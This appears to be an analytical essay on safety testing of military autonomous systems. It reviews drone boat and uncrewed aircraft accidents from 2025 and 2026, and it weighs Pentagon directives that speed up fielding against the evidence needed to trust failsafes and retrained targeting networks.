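In a May 2025 exercise, the US Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats that used Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* says more than a dozen idled. The drifting boats were a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were towing them ashore until 9 a.m. the next day.

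The boats' fallback was to idle, which worked only in the sense that none of them ran out of control. The failure was in the software that triggered the idling, and many boats stopped together because they shared that software. A test that stopped one boat would not have shown how a dozen drifting boats affect the traffic around them. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force" unless the software configuration was corrected and checked immediately. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril attributes the towing to a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed.

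In the next accident, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain overboard. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether it came from a person or a technical malfunction, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

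Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) carries a later Reuters report in which a person with direct knowledge blamed the accident on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* excerpts an account, probably of the same accident, in which an operator switched on autonomy mode by mistake. The defence company L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software, said that the operator did not work for it.

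Even if the operator did press the wrong control, the design let one mistaken command start an engine under tow. Engineers reportedly added two failsafes, a physical button that blocks such commands and a prominent display of each boat's current mode. A hazard analysis could have suggested both beforehand by covering the case where a start command arrives at the wrong time.

In July one drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the second boat approaching at high speed. Stopping protected the first boat from further errors by its own software but left it in the second boat's path. The reports do not explain why the second boat failed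 to avoid it. Its collision avoidance may have been absent, switched off or faulty, and each would need a different correction.

The Pentagon then indefinitely paused an L3Harris contract worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. The company said it stood behind the safety of its software.

The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the two companies ran a 368-ton vessel near Long Beach for about three and a half hours in a 2026 sea trial, and demonstrated its emergency responses to system failures. The companies' account does not give the number or type of failures. Even if the vessel had handled ten failures without a problem, its emergency responses could still fail up to 26% of the time, at the 95% confidence limit.

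### Falling drones and a wrong weight

Aircraft trials have produced similar accidents. In January 2025, Anduril's Ghost X, an uncrewed helicopter, spun out of control during training in Germany. The company says it found and fixed the cause. That August, an Anduril interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres. In November, the company's Altius drones crashed twice in US Air Force tests, once after falling 2.4 kilometres. In another Altius trial, a check at a separate site revealed a software fault that made the launch tube recoil dangerously. The team paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew two days later.

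The most thoroughly explained case from 2026 is the loss of a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. It crashed shortly after take-off in the California desert on 6 April, and the company paused flights the same day (General Atomics, *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident*, 2026). Its *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

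This was a software fault, and nothing in the company's explanation suggests operator error. General Atomics said its procedures and safeguards had worked as intended and nobody was hurt, according to GeekWeek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie*. That may be true of the safeguards for people, such as flying over empty desert, but no safeguard saved the aircraft. A backup controller that used the same wrong weight would probably have failed too, so the usual advice to give a failsafe its own sensors should also apply to its stored data.

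Testers can inject this kind of error on the ground by entering weights that are 5%, 10% and 20% wrong into the autopilot and seeing when a simulated aircraft becomes uncontrollable. In its public explanation, the company did not say whether anyone had done this before the crash.

General Atomics announced the return to flight on 21 May, after the company and the Air Force had reviewed the corrected software. Four weeks later, the Air Force awarded production contracts to General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). If the new software had flown three times a day without trouble in those four weeks, those 84 flights would have ruled out only a failure rate above about 3.5%.

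Where investigators have explained these accidents, they found that faults in ordinary control software, communications and operating modes caused the harm. None of the published explanations involves a learned component misreading an image. A programme that spends its whole test budget on target recognition would miss these faults.

### Two arguments for speed

After the crash, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's purchases of fighters and advanced aircraft, defended the uncrewed jet programme. He says in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response validated a decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". Anduril similarly says that its reported failures are a tiny fraction of the thousands of tests that more than 200 of its engineers run each year. It is safer to discover a fault through a crash over an empty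 range than in combat. The Air Force also kept an exercise going that week with Anduril's competing jet, so buying two designs limited the delay.

This argument is persuasive, but it supports testing earlier and more often. It does not support fielding a weapon with less evidence.

The other argument for speed does mean accepting less evidence in some cases. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons to units faster. It requires officials who review and approve requests to treat delay as an operational risk, as Vincent reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (2026). According to the department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must also use relevant earlier test data and approvals, and must issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or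 manageable risk. They must explain any refusal in writing. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office.

Under Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, the services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports that a corrected version dated 5 November changed who handles the legal reviews, and that officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

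Delay does kill people, because each month of review leaves troops exposed at any base without a working defence against attack drones. When five services each repeat the same test of the same gun, the last four tests add little. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, which is sensible. Corrections can also come too late. At Dhahran, the new Patriot software arrived the day after the attack.

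However, the memorandum's incentives are uneven. An official who refuses must send a signed explanation to the counter-drone task force, but the announcement mentions no such requirement for an official who approves a weapon that later hits a light aircraft. It does state that the memorandum does not permit anyone to compromise public safety. Thirty days is enough for about 300 trials at ten a day, so an official who starts at once can meet the deadline and still check a failsafe's failure rate to within 1%. It is too short to gather evidence for a rate of 1 in 10,000 unless fault injection provides a shortcut.

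### Who will test for the Autonomous Warfare Command?

The same pressure for speed is shaping the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September to build it within a year. Vincent reports that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command is still a concept, and some of the powers Hegseth wants for it may need new legislation, according to The National Law Review. The project is designing a procurement process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Army also wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous combat vehicles, breaching systems and other equipment by fiscal year 2028.

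A joint task force for autonomous warfare is expected to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A provision in the Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. One advantage is that the troops who will use a weapon know which conditions matter and can repeat tests whenever the enemy changes its jamming. But an organisation whose success depends on fielding drones quickly would also judge whether they are ready. The independent test office is half its former size, so fewer outsiders can check that judgement. Disclosing the number of failsafe trials and failures, at least to Congress, would help without slowing the tests.

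### When is a model update a material change?

The announcement of the counter-drone memorandum does not define "material change". Suppose an automatic gun protects an air base, and engineers retrain its neural network to recognise a new type of attack drone. The barrel, ammunition and mount are the same, so the supplier could argue that nothing material has changed. A safety official could reply that new weights make a new configuration, in which case the ban on repeat reviews does not apply.

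The condition is also circular, because officials must repeat the review if the change creates a new risk, but they may need a test to find out whether it does. Higher overall accuracy does not rule out a new risk, because the update may still have introduced negative flips.

A practical rule would treat an update as material if it could change what the weapon attacks or whether a failsafe acts in time. Most retraining is material to target recognition and to any monitor that uses the network's outputs, but usually not to the explosives, the safe-and-arm device or the mount. Officials could keep the old review of those parts and repeat only the tests that the network affects. A new type of target or a switch from human approval to automatic fire would need a wider review, because the weapon's use would also have changed.

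As a quick first check, engineers could run the retrained network overnight on 1,000 varied recordings of light aircraft. If it labels none of them as an attack drone, the error rate is probably below 0.3%. Whether that is low enough depends on how the base uses the gun. If 400 light aircraft pass each month, an error rate of 0.3% would mean about one false alarm a month. An operator who has a minute to look at each target could catch the mistake. A gun that fires automatically might shoot the aircraft down, so engineers would need far more evidence before installing the update.
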